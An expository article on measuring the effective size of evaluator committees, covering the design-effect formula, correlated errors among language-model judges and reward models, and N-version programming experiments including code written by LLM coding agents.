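# Measuring the effective size and independence of a committee of reviewers, judges or reward models

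## Why counting members overstates a committee's reliability

Many decisions rely on several evaluators. A journal sends a paper to three reviewers. A software developer has several language models grade the same chatbot reply, and engineers run separately written programs on one input and take the output that most of them produce. A committee is any set of evaluators whose verdicts or scores are combined. Each evaluator is a member, and each thing they judge (a paper, an answer, a program input) is an item. A committee of language-model judges is usually called a panel. A committee of reward models, which learn from preference data to score answers, is called an ensemble.

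People add members to a committee so that their mistakes will cancel, but mistakes cancel only to the extent that they differ. If nine members misjudge the same items in the same direction, combining their judgments gives the same result as using one member alone. Most real committees fall somewhere between that case and full independence. The effective number, n_eff, is the number of independent members that would perform as well as the actual committee. Performance is usually measured by the variance of the average error, but other measures can give a different n_eff for the same committee.

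### Majority voting with independent errors

Much of the optimism about committees goes back to a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician Condorcet. If every member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the (odd) number of members and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

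If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The same calculation gives 90.1% for nine members and about 98% for twenty-five. The individual members are no more accurate in a larger committee. The whole gain comes from the second premise, independence, because one member's mistake doesn't make the others any less likely to outvote it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the appeal of language-model panels to this reasoning.

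### From shared error to the effective number

Numerical scores make it easiest to see what happens when the second premise fails. Let a member's error on an item be its score minus the correct score, as the answer key gives it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of member j into two parts:

e_j = c + u_j

Here c is the shared error, which changes from item to item but is the same for every member on a given item, and u_j is the individual error, peculiar to member j. Assume that the parts are independent of one another, that each averages zero over the items, and that every member's error has the same variance σ². (The variance is the mean squared distance of the errors from their own mean, so a larger variance means larger typical errors.)

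Now average the scores of k members. The mean of k copies of c is still c, so averaging does nothing to the shared error. The individual errors partly cancel, and the variance of their mean is Var(u)/k. Therefore

Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

The error correlation ρ measures how far two members' errors rise and fall together across items, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors in lockstep. Two members have only c in common, so the covariance of their errors is Var(c), and ρ = Var(c)/σ². In other words, ρ is the shared fraction of a member's error variance. Substituting Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ² gives

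Var(average error) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = σ²(1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k)

The expression above also follows without splitting the error into parts. The variance of a sum of k errors is the sum of k variances, each σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the expression. This derivation is more general. It covers right-or-wrong verdicts, where the error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and the average error is the share of members who are wrong. It allows some pairs to correlate more than others, because only the mean correlation enters the expression. It also allows a negative ρ, down to −1/(k − 1), where the errors cancel completely. A committee with negative ρ has an effective size larger than its number of members.

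A committee of n independent members would have an average error with variance σ²/n. Setting that equal to the variance of the actual committee and solving for n gives the design-effect formula:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula gives k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As k grows, the individual part of the variance shrinks toward zero, but the shared part, ρσ², remains. So for any positive ρ, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members join at the same mean correlation.

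Kohli measured a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges. The denominator is then 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and n_eff is 9/4.128 = 2.18, against a ceiling of 1/0.391 = 2.56. A tenth judge of the same kind would add about 0.03. Nine independent judges would cut the standard deviation of the error to a third of a single judge's, while these nine cut it to about two thirds. Lowering ρ to 0.3 among the same nine would raise n_eff to 2.65, which is more than any number of judges could reach at 0.391.

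| Members (k) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.14 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.35 | 4.31 | 2.36 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | none | 10 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Three members at ρ = 0.1 are worth 2.5 independent ones. At ρ = 0.4, a committee of any size is worth at most 2.5. At ρ = 0.6 and above, adding members after the third adds little to the effective size.

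### Members of unequal quality

The derivation assumed one σ² for everybody. Where members differ, the design-effect formula with a mean correlation describes the average of standardized errors (each member's errors divided by their own standard deviation), a condition that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) attaches to its own use of the formula. For the raw errors, Afrin and Shihab divide the members' mean variance by the variance of the average error. Written out, this is

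n_eff = k × (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / Var(e₁ + … + e_k)

or k times the sum of the variances, divided by the variance of the summed errors. With equal variances it reduces to the simpler form.

When verdicts are either right or wrong, a member with error rate q has error variance q(1 − q), so members that differ in accuracy also differ in variance. These differences in variance are often small. The error rates of Kohli's nine judges range from 28% to 36%, so their variances all fall between 0.20 and 0.23, and the simple formula is only slightly off.

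When members' error variances differ more widely, n_eff can be above 1 even if the committee is less accurate than its best member. Suppose three members have error variances of 1, 1 and 4, and every pair of errors correlates at 0.5. The variances sum to 6 and the covariances add 5, so the summed errors have variance 11 and n_eff is 3 × 6/11 = 1.64. The average error has variance 11/9 = 1.22, which is higher than the variance of either of the two better members. n_eff is still above 1 because its benchmark is a member of average variance, which is 2 here.

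### A formula from survey sampling

Survey statisticians met this problem first, when interviewers questioned several people in one neighbourhood to reduce travel. Neighbours resemble each other, so the tenth interview in a village adds less information than an interview somewhere else would. In a 1965 textbook, Leslie Kish defined the design effect as the actual sampling variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Maurice Kendall derived the expression 1 + (n − 1)ρ by counting variances and covariances, much as above, in his foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975). One of that monograph's examples has clusters of 50 people and a within-cluster correlation of 0.10. The design effect is 5.9, so the 50 interviews provide as much information as about 8.5 independent ones.

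A committee is like a cluster in a survey, with the members' errors in place of the neighbours' answers. One difference is that the nine judges' correlation of 0.391 is about twice the top of the range Kendall expected in practice, which was 0 to 0.2. The other is that a statistician who finds a high correlation in a survey can send interviewers to more villages, whereas a committee is a single cluster. Adding members is like questioning more people in the same village, and the ceiling of 1/ρ limits how much one can learn that way.

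Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied the same reasoning to expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Their sources are experts or instruments whose estimation errors have a joint distribution, usually a normal one. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts the central step. A decision maker consults J equally correlated experts and is left with some uncertainty, expressed as a variance. Clemen and Winkler asked how many independent experts would leave the same variance, and the answer is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the same expression as Kish's. They called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) extended the comparison to cases where the equivalent number of independent experts can only be bounded from above and below.

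### Four sources of shared error

Members who never meet can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two votes can correlate without influencing each other, because something else influences both.

**Hard items.** Some items mislead nearly everyone, such as a trial in which a lying witness seems honest. Suppose that members are right on 95% of easy items and 45% of misleading ones, with equal numbers of each. Each member is then right 70% of the time overall, as in the example for Condorcet's theorem. Suppose also that members err independently within each kind of item (conditional independence). A majority of nine then gets nearly all the easy items right and 38% of the misleading ones, or 69% overall. That is slightly below a single member's 70% and far below the 90.1% that the theorem gives for nine fully independent members. Across the whole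 set, the members' errors correlate at 0.30, even if the members have never communicated.

**Common training or sources.** Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compared models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most such models drew on the same counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and their errors correlated at about 0.60 on average. Hard items probably explain some of that correlation, since a sudden wave surprises every forecaster in the same week. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 language-model judges to check product labels for online shops, allows a cleaner comparison. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Harder products alone should not favour pairs from the same family, so the gap suggests that the cause is something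 models in a family share, most likely their training.

**Common instructions.** Members who read the same guidelines can misread them in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical criterion texts to three language-model judges and to Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers. The human raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions. On six of seven collections with graded scales, all four automated judges scored lower on average than the humans. The raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the criteria, though Rao and Callison-Burch cannot separate this explanation from others. Replacing the model does not fix a fault in the shared instructions, because the new model receives the same prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey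 of rubric-based judging, attributes biases such as sensitivity to the order of a rubric to the prompt itself.

Common instructions can also give every member the same bias, which ρ does not measure. Correlation measures how errors vary together around each member's own mean error, so ρ does not change if every judge marks every item half a point too low. The committee's average is then also half a point too low, and adding members does not correct it.

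**Communication between members.** Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. In the formula, this is ρ = 1 and n_eff = 1. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it can't undo the influence of earlier discussion. Discussion may also correct mistakes, which lowers σ² while raising ρ, so the average error could rise or fall.

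### Agreement is a different quantity

Correlated errors are easy to confuse with agreement, but two competent members often agree simply because both are right. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of two jurors. If the first juror thinks the defendant is guilty, that is some evidence of guilt, so it raises the chance that the second juror thinks so too. Their opinions are correlated because both depend on the truth. Dependence harms a committee when it remains once the truth is fixed, for instance if sunny weather makes both jurors lenient towards guilty and innocent defendants alike.

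The same rate of agreement can occur at very different values of ρ, the correlation between members' errors. Two members who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items, and who err independently, agree on 82% of items (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). Two members who are each right on only 60% of items can also agree on 82%, but only if both are right on 51% and both are wrong on 31%. If they erred independently, both would be wrong on only 16%, so their errors are correlated, with ρ = 0.625. The first pair is equivalent to 2 independent members, and the second to 1.23.

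Published correlations can cause the same confusion, because they may be between estimates rather than errors. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated the number of advertising pages sold in a year, and their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. Putting 0.60 into the design-effect formula would give the thirteen an effective size of 1.6. But actual sales varied from year to year, and the estimates of anyone who followed the business would have risen and fallen with them. The ρ in Clemen and Winkler's model is the correlation between errors, so the true sales must be subtracted from each estimate before calculating it.

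*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so shared correct answers cannot explain their agreement. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. This rate is not ρ either, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

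## Testing independence first: the multiversion-programming experiments

In the 1980s, software engineers began counting how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Researchers can run each program on a million test inputs and check its answers against those of a trusted reference program, so they can observe joint errors that would be far too rare to show up among human reviewers.

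In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the output that most of them produce. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed the method in the late 1970s, by analogy with redundant hardware, where two working circuits can outvote one that has worn out. By the mid-1980s it was used in real systems. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs and compared their outputs. Swedish railways did the same for signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two outputs differed.

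The analogy with hardware requires versions to fail independently. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, two independent versions fail together on one in a million. Circuits wear out for separate physical reasons, but a programming mistake is present from the first day, and two programmers may well make the same one. Some advocates were so confident in independence that they suggested testing each version less, or even buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Earlier experiments could not settle whether versions fail independently. In two of them, the researchers took agreement between two versions as a sign that both were right, which hides every shared error.

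### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), combines the results and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It produces 241 yes-or-no values for each input. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of these values differed from the reference program's.

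The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which had revealed its ambiguities. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and they sent their questions by e-mail. They received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a shared set would have filtered out common faults. All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs, which took fifteen computers from May to September 1984. Knight and Leveson estimated that this corresponds to about twenty years of operation, since each input represents an unusual event on the radar.

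The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total.

Even independent versions sometimes fail together by chance, so the test compares the number of joint failures with the number that chance would produce. Let p₁, …, p₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no version fails on an input, that exactly one fails, and that two or more fail are

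P(none) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(one) = P(none) × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(one)

If the versions failed independently, Knight and Leveson's table of failure counts would imply about 127 joint failures per million inputs, a number the paper does not print. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment, gives the same number. The observed count was 1,255. With a standard deviation of about 11, that is roughly 100 standard deviations too high (the paper gives z = 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level). Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 failed on two inputs.

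### Shared faults and shared failures

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson describe two shared faults in detail.

Four programmers who had to compare angles compared the cosines instead. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference. But the experiment supplied a function that compared numbers to limited precision, and two angles that differ at that precision can have cosines that count as equal. Each of the four versions failed in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times, but this fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

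The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the second case. This omission made one version fail on 231 test cases and another on only 37, because the rest of their code differed, but all 37 were among the 231.

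Programs that contain the same mistake may fail together rarely or nearly every time. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated faults also caused failures on the same inputs. A list of faults is therefore a poor guide to dependence, and measuring it requires counting failures input by input.

Separating the programmers by three thousand miles lowered the dependence between their versions only a little. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved versions from both universities. In the most striking pair, an Irvine version failed on all 323 inputs on which a Virginia version failed, compared with an overlap of 0.3 expected by chance. If one uses their table of cross-university failures to count each pair of versions separately, pairs from different universities failed together 1,773 times, about 30 times the 59 expected under independence.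 Pairs from the same university failed together 2,777 times, about 40 times the 69 expected.

### How much voting gained

The published tables can be used to calculate how much reliability is lost to dependence, which rejecting independence does not measure. The 27 versions failed a total of 18,962 times, so a version chosen at random fails about 702 times per million inputs.

If m versions fail on an input, they form m(m − 1)/2 failing pairs. Adding these up over the 1,255 joint failures gives 4,550, and there are 351 possible pairs of versions, so a random pair fails together on 4,550/351 = 13.0 inputs per million. The same method works for a vote among three. A trio gives the wrong result if at least two of its members fail, and an input on which m versions fail defeats

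[m(m − 1)/2] × (27 − m) + m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6

of the 2,925 possible trios. The total is 107,324, or 36.7 failures per million for the average trio.

| Failures per million inputs | If independent | Observed | Observed ÷ independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random version | 702 | 702 | 1 |
| Two random versions, both failing | 0.36 | 13.0 | 36 |
| Majority vote of three random versions | 1.09 | 36.7 | 34 |

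Voting thus cut the failure rate about 19-fold, but there were still about 34 times as many failures as there would have been if the versions had failed independently. Both numbers are averages, and one bad version accounts for half of all the failures. Excluding it would lower the single-version average to 358. Six versions never failed, so voting could not have improved on any of them.

The design-effect formula shows surprisingly little loss from correlated errors in the same data. The average covariance between two versions' errors is 13.0 − 0.36 = 12.6 per million, and the average variance of a version's errors is 698 per million. Their ratio, the error correlation ρ, is 0.018, so three versions have an effective number of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.018) = 2.9.

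Both results are correct, and the difference between them comes from how rare the failures are. If two versions each fail with probability p, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.0007, the independent term p² is about 0.5 per million and the correlation term ρp(1 − p) is about 12.6 per million, so nearly all joint failures come from the correlation. For two judges who are each wrong on 30% of items, the same ρ of 0.018 would raise the rate of joint errors only from 9% to 9.4%. The variance of the average error mostly reflects inputs on which a single version fails, and the vote corrects those failures. Rare but serious joint failures need a measure that counts them directly.

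### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had worked out how much dependence hard inputs create among programmers who never meet. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of programmers whose program would fail on x, taken over everyone who might write a version.

Now draw two programmers at random and give both programs the input x. The two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To find how often both fail in use, average this over the inputs that the system actually receives:

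P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is the joint failure rate under independence, since E[θ] is the failure rate of a random version. The excess is the variance of the difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur). Independently developed programs therefore fail dependently whenever some inputs are harder than others, which is almost always the case.

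This is the same conditional independence as in the Condorcet example with two kinds of items, except that each input is now its own kind. The covariance of two versions' errors is Var(θ) and the variance of each version's error is E[θ](1 − E[θ]), so the error correlation is ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

In Knight and Leveson's data, the standard deviation of θ is about 3,500 per million, five times its mean. If one version fails on an input, another is also more likely to fail on it. A randomly chosen version fails on 0.07% of all inputs, but on 1.8% of the inputs on which another version has failed.

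For a majority vote among N versions, Eckhardt and Lee take the probability that at least (N + 1)/2 of them fail, given θ(x), and average it over inputs. On any input where θ(x) exceeds one half, most programmers get it wrong, so adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Whether a larger committee does better therefore depends on how common such inputs are.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this dependence, because the tendency to fail together varies from input to input. Their doubt is justified, and it applies to any effective number computed from ρ. Two distributions of difficulty can have the same mean and variance, and hence the same ρ, even though only one of them contains a few inputs on which nearly every version fails. θ(x) is also hard to observe. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the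 model as mainly conceptual because its results depend on a variance that engineers can rarely estimate.

Uneven difficulty can arise even when programmers share no misconception. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a mechanism that he and a colleague found in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. An error in calculating one condition then affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on a share P₀ of inputs. If two versions independently miscalculate that condition with probabilities a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀. Their joint failure rate is abP₀, because both errors become visible on the same inputs. That is 1/P₀ times the rate that independence would predict from the visible failure rates, or 20 times if P₀ is 5%.

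The anti-missile program combines many conditions with "or", and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. According to his review, this masking could multiply joint failures in that program by ten to a hundred, a range that includes the factor of 36 in the table above. Some of the dependence that Knight and Leveson measured may therefore come more from their problem than from their programmers, although the mistakes about cosines and straight lines show that masking doesn't explain all of it.

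### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed versions to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Write θ_A(x) for the share of programs from method A that fail on x, and θ_B(x) for method B. If one version comes from each, then

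P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose that half the inputs mainly test geometry and half mainly test logic. Programs from method A fail on 0.2% of the geometry inputs and none of the logic inputs, while programs from method B do the reverse. Every program then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input per million. Instead, two programs from method A fail together on two inputs per million, and a program from method A never fails on the same input as one from method B.

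The probability that both versions in a mixed pair fail is also never higher than the average of that probability for an A pair and a B pair. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair can still be more likely to fail together than two versions from the better method, if one method is much better than the other. For a majority vote among three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for dividing the versions among methods.

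Negative dependence occurs in practice. Bishop reports two faults in the reactor programs that affected similar functions in different versions. One could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one of the two versions was right on any input. Nobody had planned this, and the dependence between faults in these programs ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Most of the strongly positive pairs came from problems in the specification, which all the teams shared.

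### The critics and the NASA experiment

Knight and Leveson's result met strong opposition, mostly from Avizienis and his former students at UCLA. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They called the programming casual and the 200-case acceptance test inadequate, and pointed to a UCLA flight-control project in which identical faults had been rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the acceptance test only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was far below the published rates from the UCLA experiments. The flight-control researchers had counted identical faults but had never tested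 whether failures coincided. Counting faults cannot show independence, because different faults can cause joint failures and identical faults do not always cause them.

Another objection was that the six-page specification left too little room for diversity, compared with 64 pages at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which makes the versions more alike. The critics also objected to counting a vote as failed when most versions were wrong in different ways, since the voter would then notice the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable output has failed too. A second count, with a separate vote on each output value, gave identical results.

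The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, but the UCLA experiments used students too. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and their program failed on the same inputs as one written by a Virginia student with none.

The critics had no data on whether versions fail independently, which was the only question Knight and Leveson claimed to have answered. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one programming problem and said that N-version programming might still be worth using. The critics had better support for their expectation that better development would reduce the number of shared faults. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with twelve versions and a stricter process. After a first round of acceptance testing, the average trio failed about 13 times less often than a single version. After the second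 round, eleven of the twelve versions contained no known fault. Careful development makes it less likely that two members of a trio are faulty, but this does not mean that faulty members fail independently.

David Eckhardt and colleagues, including both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, published the larger NASA-sponsored experiment in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers at four universities produced twenty versions of an aerospace program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from redundant sensors. Knight and Leveson report that this experiment also led its authors to reject independence.

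According to Bishop, several versions contained nearly identical faults, mostly because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. Versions with different faults also failed together. Two different mistakes in the code that detects broken sensors both took effect when a sensor's status changed, so the versions failed in the same bursts. Still, 60% to 80% of groups of three versions masked every failure, depending on the operating mode. Estimates of the average benefit differ widely. Knight and Leveson's reply, which drew on a then-unpublished report, lists failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold gain, while Bishop gives a factor of only four.

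### Failure rates too low to measure

All these experiments worked because the programs failed often enough to study. Safety requirements can allow far fewer failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft flight controls. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a less strict target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

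Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to verify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission by testing. With one copy of the system, the first failure would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies tested at once, it would take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

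Assuming independence seems to let us estimate failure rates too low to measure directly. Suppose tests show that each of three versions fails about once in a million runs. If failures are independent, two or more versions fail together with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the same three versions could have a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

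Confirming independence by experiment is as hard as measuring the system's failure rate directly, because both require observing very rare failures. The vote fails whenever two versions fail together, so a system failure rate of 10⁻⁹ requires every pair's joint failure rate to be at least that low. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

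Experiments can therefore refute independence among fairly unreliable members but cannot establish it among extremely reliable ones. This limit matters little for committees whose members are wrong on a fifth or a third of items, because their joint errors are common enough to count.

### Programs written by language models

The main practical objection to N-version programming was the cost of writing the same program several times. Language models have removed that objection, and two studies from 2026 examined whether the versions they write fail independently.

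Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write, run and revise code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five of these systems and asked each model to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

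Twenty-seven of these versions, more than half, never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. In an obtuse triangle, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter and is smaller than the circle through the corners, so these programs reported that the points did not fit when they did.

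The same mistake appeared across languages and agent systems. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both versions had failures to compare, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Versions in Python, Rust and Pascal each produced 419 joint failures. But matching failures don't always mean matching code. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran two programs that had each failed 421 times on the original inputs. On five new sets of a million inputs, their failure counts differed by at most two (for example, 432 and 431), so the faults are nearly but not quite the same.

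Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of versions. The average trio failed 131 times per million inputs, against 387 for the average single version, and they present this threefold gain as strong evidence for the practical value of voting. But most of the gain comes from outvoting one bad version, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for a single version would be 173.

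The remaining failures are consistent with eighteen of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. A random trio contains at least two of those eighteen 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is 131, almost exactly the observed average. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 18/48 = 0.375 on these inputs, and a vote among three reduces that only to 0.31. Trios of independent versions with the same failure rates would have failed about 0.3 times per million, so trios of the agents' versions failed more than 400 times as often as independent ones would have. For the students' versions, that factor was 34.

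A single specification may be unrepresentative, but a broader study had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests.

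On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected, compared with 72% on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Part of this excess must come from some tests being harder than others, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge, but joint failures make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

To measure the damage, they divide a voting group's improvement over its average member by the improvement that independent failures would have produced. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of this possible gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt barely helped.

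The least dependent pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% in groups of three, so the choice of models matters. But test results can make programs look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, yet most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it.

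None of the twelve was among the largest frontier models of the time. The stronger models had less in common with the others and also made fewer errors for a vote to correct. The most reliable mixed pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, passed every test 97% of the time under majority voting, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

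## Deciding what the effective number should count

The right measure of effective size depends on what people do with the committee's output. The average error of three of Knight and Leveson's programs has the same variance as that of 2.9 independent programs, but a vote among the three fails 34 times as often as it would if they were independent.

### Averaged scores

The design-effect formula gives the variance-equivalent number. It suits a committee whose average score is used directly as a number, such as the mean rating of a paper. Variance squares the errors, so a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one.

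### Majority votes

A vote turns the share of correct members into a single outcome, right or wrong, and only the items where that share crosses one half matter. The accuracy-equivalent number is the number of independent voters, each as accurate as the average member, whose majority would be right as often as the committee's. If each independent voter is right with probability p, a majority of m voters (m odd) is right with probability

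M(m) = Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over all j > m/2

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of m. A committee with an even number of voters that breaks ties by tossing a coin is exactly as accurate as one with one voter fewer, so an accuracy between M(1) and M(3) needs interpolation.

The beta-binomial model shows how correlation limits a vote. Each item has its own probability π that a member judges it correctly, and members err independently once π is fixed. Across items, π follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a mean accuracy p and an error correlation ρ, the two parameters of the distribution are

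a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

A higher ρ pushes π towards 0 and 1, so there are more items that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. In a very large committee, the share of correct votes on an item is close to π, so the majority is right exactly when π is above one half. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the limit of the majority's accuracy as 1 − I(a, b), where I(a, b) is the probability that π is below one half. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.39, a is 1.095, b is 0.469 and the limit is 74.8%.

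| Voters | Majority accuracy, independent | Majority accuracy, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74.8% |

In this model, no committee with a correlation of 0.39 can match three independent voters. Interpolating between one and three independent voters gives an effective number of 1.9 for nine voters and 2.1 for an unlimited number. The variance-equivalent numbers are slightly higher, at 2.2 and 2.6.

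With three voters, the model reduces to a short formula for how much a vote gains over a single member:

gain = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)²/(1 + ρ)

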